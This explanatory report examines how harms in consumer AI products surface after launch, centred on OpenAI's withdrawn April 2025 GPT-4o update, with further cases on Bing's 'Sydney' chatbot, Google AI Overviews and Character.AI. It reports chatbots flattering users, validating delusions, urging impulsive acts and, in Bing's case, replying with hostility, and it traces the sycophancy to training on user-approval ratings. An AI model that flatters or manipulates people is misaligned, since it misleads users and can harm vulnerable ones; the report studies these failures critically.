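# Detecting harms in consumer AI products after rapid user growth, and the limits of testing before launch

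## What is tested before release, and what changes as users arrive?

A consumer AI product is an application that runs on an AI model and that the public uses directly, such as a chatbot, an image generator or a personal assistant. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Pre-launch testing is the set of checks a company makes before the public can use a model or product. It stops some harmful releases, but other harms become known only in live use, sometimes after a product has gained several hundred million users.

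Unlike the makers of most consumer goods, chatbot companies keep changing their products while people use them. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, and over the following year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Users received these updates without installing anything. A company therefore repeats pre-launch testing every few months, on a product that people already use.

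### The sequence for a chatbot update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. OpenAI published it days after withdrawing an update that had made the model flatter its users. It lists types of check but gives the position of only one, the A/B test, which follows the safety checks. Other companies may work differently, and OpenAI promised changes in the same document. The checks below are in their usual order.

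To produce a candidate for these checks, engineers take a model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into a single model for review.

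Offline evaluation means running a fixed set of prompts through the candidate model and scoring the replies, without live users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The tests cover only what somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI did not say that a poor score would automatically block a launch.

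OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a release. They check whether a model meets the company's safety bar, and in May 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as when a user mentions suicide or asks about health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but used them more to track progress over time than to stop a particular release. OpenAI could in principle have released a model that invented facts somewhat more often than its predecessor.

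In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. They look for ways around the safeguards against known harms, and for harms nobody has listed yet. OpenAI counted red-teaming among its safety evaluations and said the findings had always carried weight in the final decision. It used both employees and outsiders, but only for frontier models (the most capable ones) and models that introduce a risky new product surface. An ordinary update to a chatbot's tone seems to fit neither category, so it might reach the public without any red-teaming.

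Hands-on testing by experts is less formal. Experienced staff talk at length with the candidate model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. These sessions, which OpenAI nicknamed "vibe checks", are meant to catch what the automated scores and the A/B test miss. The testers had little formal power to block a launch. In April 2025 some of them felt that the update was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Afterwards the company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good.

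An A/B test is a comparison in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI ran it on a small number of people and looked at aggregate data on how they used the new version and whether they liked it, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and preferences between two replies shown side by side. The test is part of pre-launch testing, but its participants are ordinary users with real problems, so any harm they suffer is already harm in live use. OpenAI also planned, in some cases, an earlier "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a version and give direct feedback.

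The last step is the rollout to everyone else. In a staged rollout, the company releases the new version to a growing share of users, with a check before each increase. The product has already launched by this point, so the company decides whether to pause the rollout, repair the new version or carry out a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version.

### Three kinds of harm

These checks cover some harms much better than others, and it helps to separate deliberate misuse, product failure and cumulative harm.

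Deliberate misuse is harm that the user intends. For example, a user asks for a convincing email that appears to come from a bank, or for a humiliating picture of a classmate, and the product supplies it. The victim may never have used the product. Most of OpenAI's blocking evaluations in 2025 addressed this kind of harm. It is well suited to testing before release because malicious requests can often be recognised from their wording, and testers can write them themselves.

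In a product failure, a user asks something in good faith and gets a false or unsafe answer. For example, a parent asks how much of a medicine a small child can take, and the model states the wrong dose in a confident tone. Offline evaluation works well for these failures when an expert can write down the correct answer. It works less well when the problem is the manner of the reply, such as warmly endorsing a user's plan to resign without savings, because reasonable people will disagree about what the model should have written.

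Cumulative harm builds over many exchanges, each of which may look harmless alone. A user might come back every night for reassurance and gradually stop confiding in anyone else, without ever receiving a reply that a reviewer would mark as wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April 2025 update, OpenAI conceded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's dealings with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, it added that it was researching emotional reliance, but that this work was not yet part of the process for approving a release.

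One behaviour can fall under more than one heading. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It is a product failure when a model praises one bad decision, and a cumulative harm when the model confirms the same false belief every day for months.

The three also differ in how likely users are to complain. A person who receives a plainly wrong answer may press the thumbs-down button. A fraudster who gets what he asked for has no reason to, and a flattered user may well press thumbs-up. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to plainly wrong answers but a poor guide to fraud and flattery.

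### How many people use ChatGPT

OpenAI measures ChatGPT's audience in weekly users. It published the March 2025 figure in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) and the March 2026 figure in a later announcement. The October 2025 figure is on OpenAI's (2025) page for DevDay, its annual developer conference. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) also records that number, which chief executive Sam Altman gave on stage along with the figure for 2023.

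The remaining user counts come from press reports of the company's statements. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces 400 Million Weekly Active Users For its Products* gives the count for December 2024, and Samaa TV gives the one for August 2025. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* and ПРАЙМ's Russian-language *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) both give the number from DevDay 2026. The most recent figure comes from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

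| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | Willison |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Thurrott |
| 31 March 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | about 700 million | Samaa TV |
| 6 October 2025 | over 800 million | OpenAI; Willison |
| 31 March 2026 | over 900 million | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | NDTV; ПРАЙМ |
| December 2026 | more than 1.2 billion | Mediasat |

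All of these are the company's own counts. The table leaves out OpenAI's 2026 announcement of one billion "active users" because the statement CTV News quoted did not specify a period. Comparisons with rivals need similar care. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* puts Google's Gemini app at a billion users and Meta AI at more than a billion, but both companies count monthly users, which includes people who open the product only once a month.

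Growth also came in bursts. In April 2025, Altman suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks, helped by a viral new image generator (Nolan, 2025). The published user counts, which rose from 500 million at the end of March to about 700 million in August, do not show a doubling that fast. His remark is better evidence that the company saw a sudden surge than of how large the surge was.

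### What growth changes

A larger audience affects the risk from a product in several ways, and a company can face any one of them without the others.

The simplest change is that a rare failure gets more chances to occur. Messages are a better measure of this than users. People sent ChatGPT one billion messages a day in December 2024, according to Thurrott, and more than three billion a day by August 2025, according to Samaa TV. Weekly users grew about 2.3-fold over the same months, so the average user was sending more messages. A fault that appears once in ten million messages would have occurred about 100 times a day at the earlier volume and 300 times a day at the later one, even if the model had not changed.

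Growth also brings new kinds of users. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its 500 million weekly users came from "every culture and context" and that one default personality could not suit them all. The company did not break that number down, so there is little evidence about who the later users were. They may well differ from early adopters in language, age, health or experience of how chatbots go wrong. If so, test prompts that reflect the earlier audience will represent them poorly, and a reply that was harmless to most of the first hundred million users may be dangerous to some later ones.

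Existing users can also change what they use the product for. In the clearest case on record, people began to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI said it had not seen as much a year before. OpenAI named this as one of the main lessons of spring 2025. Such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A model can therefore pass evaluations that were adequate when they were written, and then be used as something close to a counsellor.

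Finally, as a product gains users, more people are exposed to a harm before the company fixes it. Time to detection runs from when a harm first occurs in live use to when the company recognizes it, and the repair takes further time. Suppose a company takes four days to notice a bad update and begin to reverse it, roughly as long as OpenAI took in April 2025. If the product has 1.2 billion weekly users instead of 500 million, and they use it in similar ways, those four days expose about 2.4 times as many people. To keep the number exposed constant, the company would have to cut the delay by more than half.

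Growth also makes some harms easier to detect. A larger audience produces more complaints, and a pattern that would be invisible among ten thousand users may stand out among a billion. This helps most with faults that users recognise and report, and much less with cumulative harm, where the person affected may be content with every reply.

### Features that start with an audience

ChatGPT took about two years to reach 300 million weekly users, which gave its makers time to learn how people used it. A feature added to a popular product has no such growth period. OpenAI had just opened its new image tool to ChatGPT's free users when it published its figure of 500 million weekly users on 31 March 2025. Altman said that a million people had signed up within an hour, and Axios' *OpenAI wins fresh funding — and momentum* (2025) presumed the image tool was the reason. Those newcomers were few compared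 with the hundreds of millions of people who already had accounts.

By 2026, such additions were arriving in batches. Scribner (2026), in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, counted more than 20 new products and features at DevDay on 29 September. Some were for developers or businesses. Others were added directly to ChatGPT, where outside companies such as Adobe can now offer their own software, so even a third party's new tool may start with access to ChatGPT's existing users.

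A company can make growth more gradual by limiting who gets a feature at first. OpenAI did this with "dots", agents that run continuously and can watch a user's email and calendar or carry out tasks on websites. At launch, only Pro subscribers and some business plans had access. By December, Mediasat reports, OpenAI had extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, but the linked payment service was still limited to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, who must confirm every purchase. Some limits exist for reasons other than safety. NDTV reports that dots were initially unavailable to individual users in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom because of regulation. Such a delay keeps the early audience smaller, but it reveals harms early only if the company studies what happens to the people who already have the feature.

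## How did a ChatGPT update pass its tests and fail in use?

In April 2025 OpenAI ran its usual checks for model updates on a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The results were good enough for the company to release the new version to everyone. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

Most public knowledge of the case comes from two reports that OpenAI published within about a week of the launch and a New York Times investigation published seven months later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the newspaper's investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI and the newspaper largely agree on the dates and the cause, but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem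 before launch and how good the restored version was.

Some of the flattery was comic, as when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* (2025) quotes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT congratulated them on "stepping into something very big". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

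### What changed in training

The update combined several candidate improvements meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have helped tip the model into sycophancy once engineers combined them.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

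Adjustments that seem harmless when tested separately can cause a failure when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses only two signals, the primary one and user approval. A frank reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. Now suppose two adjustments each lower that weight by 8 percentage points. Either one alone lowers it to 72%, and the frank reply still wins by 7.16 to 6.84, so testing either one alone would reveal no problem. Together they lower it to 64%, and the flattering reply wins by 7.08 to 6.92, so training would make flattery more likely.

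OpenAI's two reports give neither the actual weights nor the test results for each change, so outsiders cannot check the diagnosis. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a compatible account, in which staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The role of memory is less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

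It is also unclear how new this use of ratings was. In its first report, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it taught its models. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, took the fuller report to mean that the company had not used the ratings this way before. This surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for years.

If a Wall Street Journal report is right, other kinds of user preference had shaped GPT-4o earlier. ziyunli quotes the newspaper's description of a method that staff called "local user preference optimization" in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning,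 but users liked them. Engineers therefore kept using such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. On that account, the April update strengthened an existing pressure to please users.

### What each test showed

Engineers had produced many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations went on to A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily when using it, four employees told the newspaper.

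OpenAI's account of these stages is similar but less detailed. The company's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No evaluation that informed the launch decision specifically tracked sycophancy. This was odd, because OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

The idea of testing for sycophancy was not new either. In 2021 a researcher had described the risk of models that seek human approval above all else, and in 2022 Anthropic, a rival company, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI was still developing its own when it launched HH, so it had recognised the behaviour as a fault but had not yet made it grounds for failing a candidate model.

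The good A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because training had just rewarded the model for replies that earned approval, and the test measured approval and usage. A model that had learned to flatter would tend to do well on both. OpenAI later conceded that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

Only the expert testers noticed the problem, and the two accounts differ on what they noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH had seemed off to them because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.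 Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding, but they suggest different things about what managers could have known. In OpenAI's version, the testers felt a vague unease, while in the newspaper's they had a good description of the fault before anyone outside the trial had used the model. The newspaper's version is more detailed and has several sources, though they are unnamed and the article does not date the Slack channel. OpenAI made the mistake, so it has some reason to prefer the vaguer account.

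### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI says it had to decide whether some experts' subjective concerns alone justified withholding an update that had done well in evaluations and in the A/B test. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company had also expected users to find the change fairly subtle.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe commercial context missing from the company's reports. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of the product's success. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

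That is a fair reason to collect the number, but people may also come back because a chatbot tells them that their ideas are brilliant. Users were more likely to return daily to HH, which fits either explanation. The employees' evidence shows that HH had this advantage and that managers preferred the metrics to the tone team's opinion, but not that anyone knowingly accepted a harmful model to increase use.

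### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. In its *Model Release Notes* for 25 April, the company told users about better problem-solving and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at launch that he also admitted the model still "glazes too much" (gushes over people) and promised a fix.

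Over the weekend OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, while people posted examples of the flattery online. By Sunday the company was sure something was wrong. That day Altman wrote that the "last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Fortune reported.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI made the quickest fix available, which was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new text. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user’s vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

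An OpenAI employee initially blamed the old prompt for the behaviour. The company later confirmed that the phrase about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new wording was a stopgap. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) relays comments from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, on why instructions alone might not be enough. He argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is part of the model and engineers cannot simply switch it off.

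The full rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday morning, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that the rollback had reached everyone, including paying users, by late Tuesday.

Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the wider rollout, and the last users were exposed for about five days. Detection took longer if counted from the A/B test, when ordinary users first used HH, but OpenAI did not publish the dates of that test.

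The company also did not say how many people received a sycophantic reply, or how many minded. The complaints came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who are not a random sample. Quite possibly, the average user still liked HH, as the A/B test had suggested. The case against the update is that it misled people and could encourage them to do harmful things, which would be true even if it was popular.

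### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's two reports contain about a dozen commitments. The best evidence that the company followed through is for sycophancy evaluations, which it said in May it was adding to its launch process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, gives results from an offline sycophancy evaluation. The test messages resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040.

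OpenAI also began to look for sycophancy in its A/B tests, which had no suitable measure of it in April. In a random sample of replies from early tests of the main GPT-5 model, the share of sycophantic replies was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. In training, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

These are substantial changes, though OpenAI designed the measures and applied them to its own model. Training against a sycophancy score could improve the offline result more than it improves real conversations, so the A/B figures are more persuasive. But those figures are relative, and readers cannot tell from a 69% fall how many sycophantic replies remained. The system card also gives no score at which OpenAI would refuse to launch.

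The GPT-5 system card described emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance later, in the October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which compared the default model of mid-August with one launched on 3 October.

Other promises left a more uneven trail, mostly in the release notes, which here run to August 2026.

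| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Announce even subtle updates | Mostly kept. Entries cover small changes of tone, including one in March 2026 that cut "teaser-style" phrases. However, a reduction on 10 January 2026 in how long one model thinks before answering appears only in an entry of 4 February. |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | Partly kept. OpenAI listed limitations for a voice upgrade and a new reasoning model in June 2025, but not for five updates to its Instant chat models between January and May 2026. |
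| In some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | No mention in the release notes. |
| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept. By November 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. |
| Explore ways for the public to influence default behaviour | Some action. OpenAI used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Model Spec. |

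OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when the A/B test looked good. Outsiders can hardly verify whether it keeps this promise, because the release notes list models that reached the public and would normally omit a launch that OpenAI blocked.

They do record another faulty update that reached users. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI found this problem without needing a public outcry, though only after release.

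OpenAI had also said it was changing how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It has published little about how it measures this, and commercial pressure did not ease. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025 and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal is compatible with caring about long-term satisfaction, but daily use is much easier to measure.

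### The problem that was already there

In its first report, OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, released in late March, and report that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's own statements support the newspaper here. Altman blamed the "last couple of" updates in his post, so he did not think the trouble had begun with HH. OpenAI also reported in the GPT-5 card that it adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service after the rollback. Neither statement shows how sycophantic GG was, and OpenAI has not published a score for comparing it with HH or earlier versions.

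There had been other warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that the emails had put a new kind of behaviour "on our radar".

The emails described wonderful conversations, so they were easy to misread as praise for the product. OpenAI also had no routine way to find out how common such conversations were. Its investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

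That same month, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published findings on the emotional effects of ChatGPT. They had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company set the idea aside until months later, after hearing how badly some users were affected.

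The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March, before HH existed, and took his own life in April. Some of the most serious reports therefore concern more than the few days when HH was in use. These cases don't establish how often such crises occur, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

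The fault in the April update was easier to recognise than the older problem. The model's manner changed abruptly for everyone, and many people complained over the same weekend. OpenAI also had an earlier version ready to restore. The older problem had no clear starting point, and it affected people who were often delighted with the replies, in conversations that the company was not searching for signs of distress. A rollback could not fix it because the earlier version had it too.

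OpenAI was also slow to fix the problem. In August 2025, about five months after the emails, it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. It tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time but quickly restored it for paying subscribers, many of whom were attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. OpenAI publicly cited declining use when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback.

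## What did other consumer AI products reveal only after launch?

The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update appeared in a chatbot that already had hundreds of millions of users, but other consumer AI products have failed after launch in different circumstances. Microsoft released its Bing chatbot through a waitlist. Google released AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to most of their first audience in a week. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, let teenagers chat freely for more than a year after a family sued over a boy's death. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users complained that it had removed an earlier model.

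These cases mostly involve product failure or cumulative harm. They provide little evidence about deliberate misuse of image and video tools, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 app or the chatbot Grok, which people used to make sexualised edits to pictures in late 2025 and early 2026.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft launched its new Bing in early February 2023 with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In two weeks, Microsoft admitted more than one million people in 169 countries from the waitlist, according to the company's *The new Bing preview experience arrives on Bing and Edge Mobile apps* (2023).

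Microsoft had tested its new version of Bing for months before launch. *The new Bing* (2023), the company's description of its safety work, dates the earliest red-teaming of GPT-4 to late summer 2022. Specialists then red-teamed the Bing application over many rounds, and other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it.

About a week after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, users were complaining of hostile and emotional replies, Pringle (2023) reported in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. In the best-known exchange, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

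In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft traced the chatbot's problems to long conversations. It said that after 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft had expected people to use the chatbot for search, and it admitted that it "didn’t fully envision" them using it for social entertainment.

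User ratings showed little sign of this. In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were positive. People were rating answers to searches, so the ratings could be good even if the chatbot behaved strangely in long conversations.

Microsoft then limited each session to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* justified the cap by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes the chatbot's replies, those conversations had about 25 questions, well past the point where trouble could begin. So at least 10,000 in every million conversations had entered the risky range.

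The five-turn cap prevented failures that occurred only in longer sessions. Microsoft soon relaxed it, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reports a limit of 15 turns per session, the length at which Microsoft had first described problems. Microsoft's posts on the problem do not give the rate of hostile replies before or after the cap, so it is unclear whether the chatbot had improved or users just had fewer turns in which to provoke such replies.

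Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022. According to Gupta, a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had replied that nobody would listen to a report of its behaviour, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled what Roose and others saw later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

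If Gupta's post was accurate, the behaviour had appeared in live use about 12 weeks before the February complaints. Microsoft could then have found it without better laboratory testing if someone had passed the forum complaint to the people building Bing. But according to one observer Mollman quotes, the service representative who answered had no idea what was going on.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft had already withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, from Twitter in 2016, soon after users drew racist and sexist messages from it.

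The biggest change since 2023 is in how people use chatbots. Microsoft considered a two-hour session notable then. In 2025, the New York Times reported that Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and had come to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical theory. Limiting sessions to five turns would have prevented this, but it would also make a modern assistant useless for much of what people want from it. In August 2025, OpenAI took the milder step of suggesting breaks during long sessions.

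### AI Overviews and the question nobody had asked

Google had far more experience with its product before launch. Reid (2024), who ran Google Search, wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that people had already used AI Overviews "billions of times" in Search Labs, where volunteers try experimental features. On 14 May 2024 Google began giving the feature to everyone in the United States, and Reid expected hundreds of millions of people to have it that week.

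Google had also red-teamed the feature, run it on samples of typical queries and tested it on a share of live search traffic. Reports of absurd answers still began within days. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes one overview that suggested eating a rock a day and another that listed glue as a pizza ingredient.

Google's explanation later that month, titled *AI Overviews*, attributed the rock advice to a lack of web pages on the subject. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed it. One of the only sites to address the question belonged to a geological software company, which had republished a satirical article, and the overview summarised that article accurately. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where people often joke. Both answers could have passed a check for invented facts because each had a source.

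Google said that people had shared many faked screenshots of AI Overviews, including some with dangerous advice about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and that those overviews had never appeared. Public complaints alerted the company quickly, but someone still had to check which were real.

Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and user-written content, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. It also added restrictions for health searches.

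Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover content such as harmful or obscene material, so the figure can miss wrong answers that break no policy. It also counts unique queries, so a bad answer to a popular question counts once however many people see it. On accuracy, Google said only that overviews were on a par with featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from web pages.

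For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Jacob Montgomery and two colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026. According to the university's summary (WashU, 2026), overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, but for nearly 65% of those worded as questions. The team split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and found that about 11% had no support in the cited pages or contradicted them.

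Those totals average roughly 13 claims per overview, including one or two that the overview's sources did not support. Unsupported claims can still be true, and trending topics are not typical of all searches, so the study is better evidence about whether readers can rely on the citations than about how often Google misinforms them.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an accuracy test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi judged 85% of overviews correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had changed the underlying model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

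Google said the study had "serious holes", and some of its objections are fair. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose because at least one AI model had answered each one wrong. People do not normally search for such things, so multiplying a 9% error rate by Google's daily traffic, as some coverage did, gives a poor estimate of how many wrong answers people see. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers. The improvement between the two rounds is more credible than either score, since both rounds used the same benchmark.

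Google's 2024 changes probably reduced the problem of jokes and forum posts in overviews. The Washington University team found that overviews relied less on user-written content than the ordinary first page of results did, which fits what Google said it had changed. But Oumi found Facebook and Reddit among the four most cited sources, and Google has not published error rates from before and after the changes.

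Google's AI Overviews continued to have problems with health information. In January 2026, about 20 months after launch, Google removed the overviews for certain searches about liver tests. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) says an investigation had found that the summaries gave normal ranges without accounting for age, sex or ethnicity. The removal covered only specific phrases, which seems almost the same as fixing queries one by one, although Google had said in 2024 that it did not simply do that. A month later, Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported in the Guardian that the company was playing down warnings that its medical summaries might be wrong.

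The liver-test answers are in some ways a worse failure than the advice to eat rocks. Few people will eat a rock because a search page recommends it, but someone with blood test results may well believe a plausible range and not see a doctor. They would also have no reason to post a screenshot of the answer. The audience for such answers has kept growing. Google counted more than 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

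### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with invented personalities and talk to those that others have made. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company markets its product as "AI that feels alive". The harm at issue built up while the service was running, so there is no faulty update to withdraw and no obvious launch date to count from.

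In October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, filed a wrongful death lawsuit against Character.AI, alleging that its product contributed to his death. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that he had formed sexual relationships with chatbots on the app, and that the company introduced changes on the day of the lawsuit to stop minors from having sexual conversations with them.

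A year later, after more lawsuits, Character.AI went much further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day, with the limit to be reduced over the following weeks. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* adds that the company had received feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

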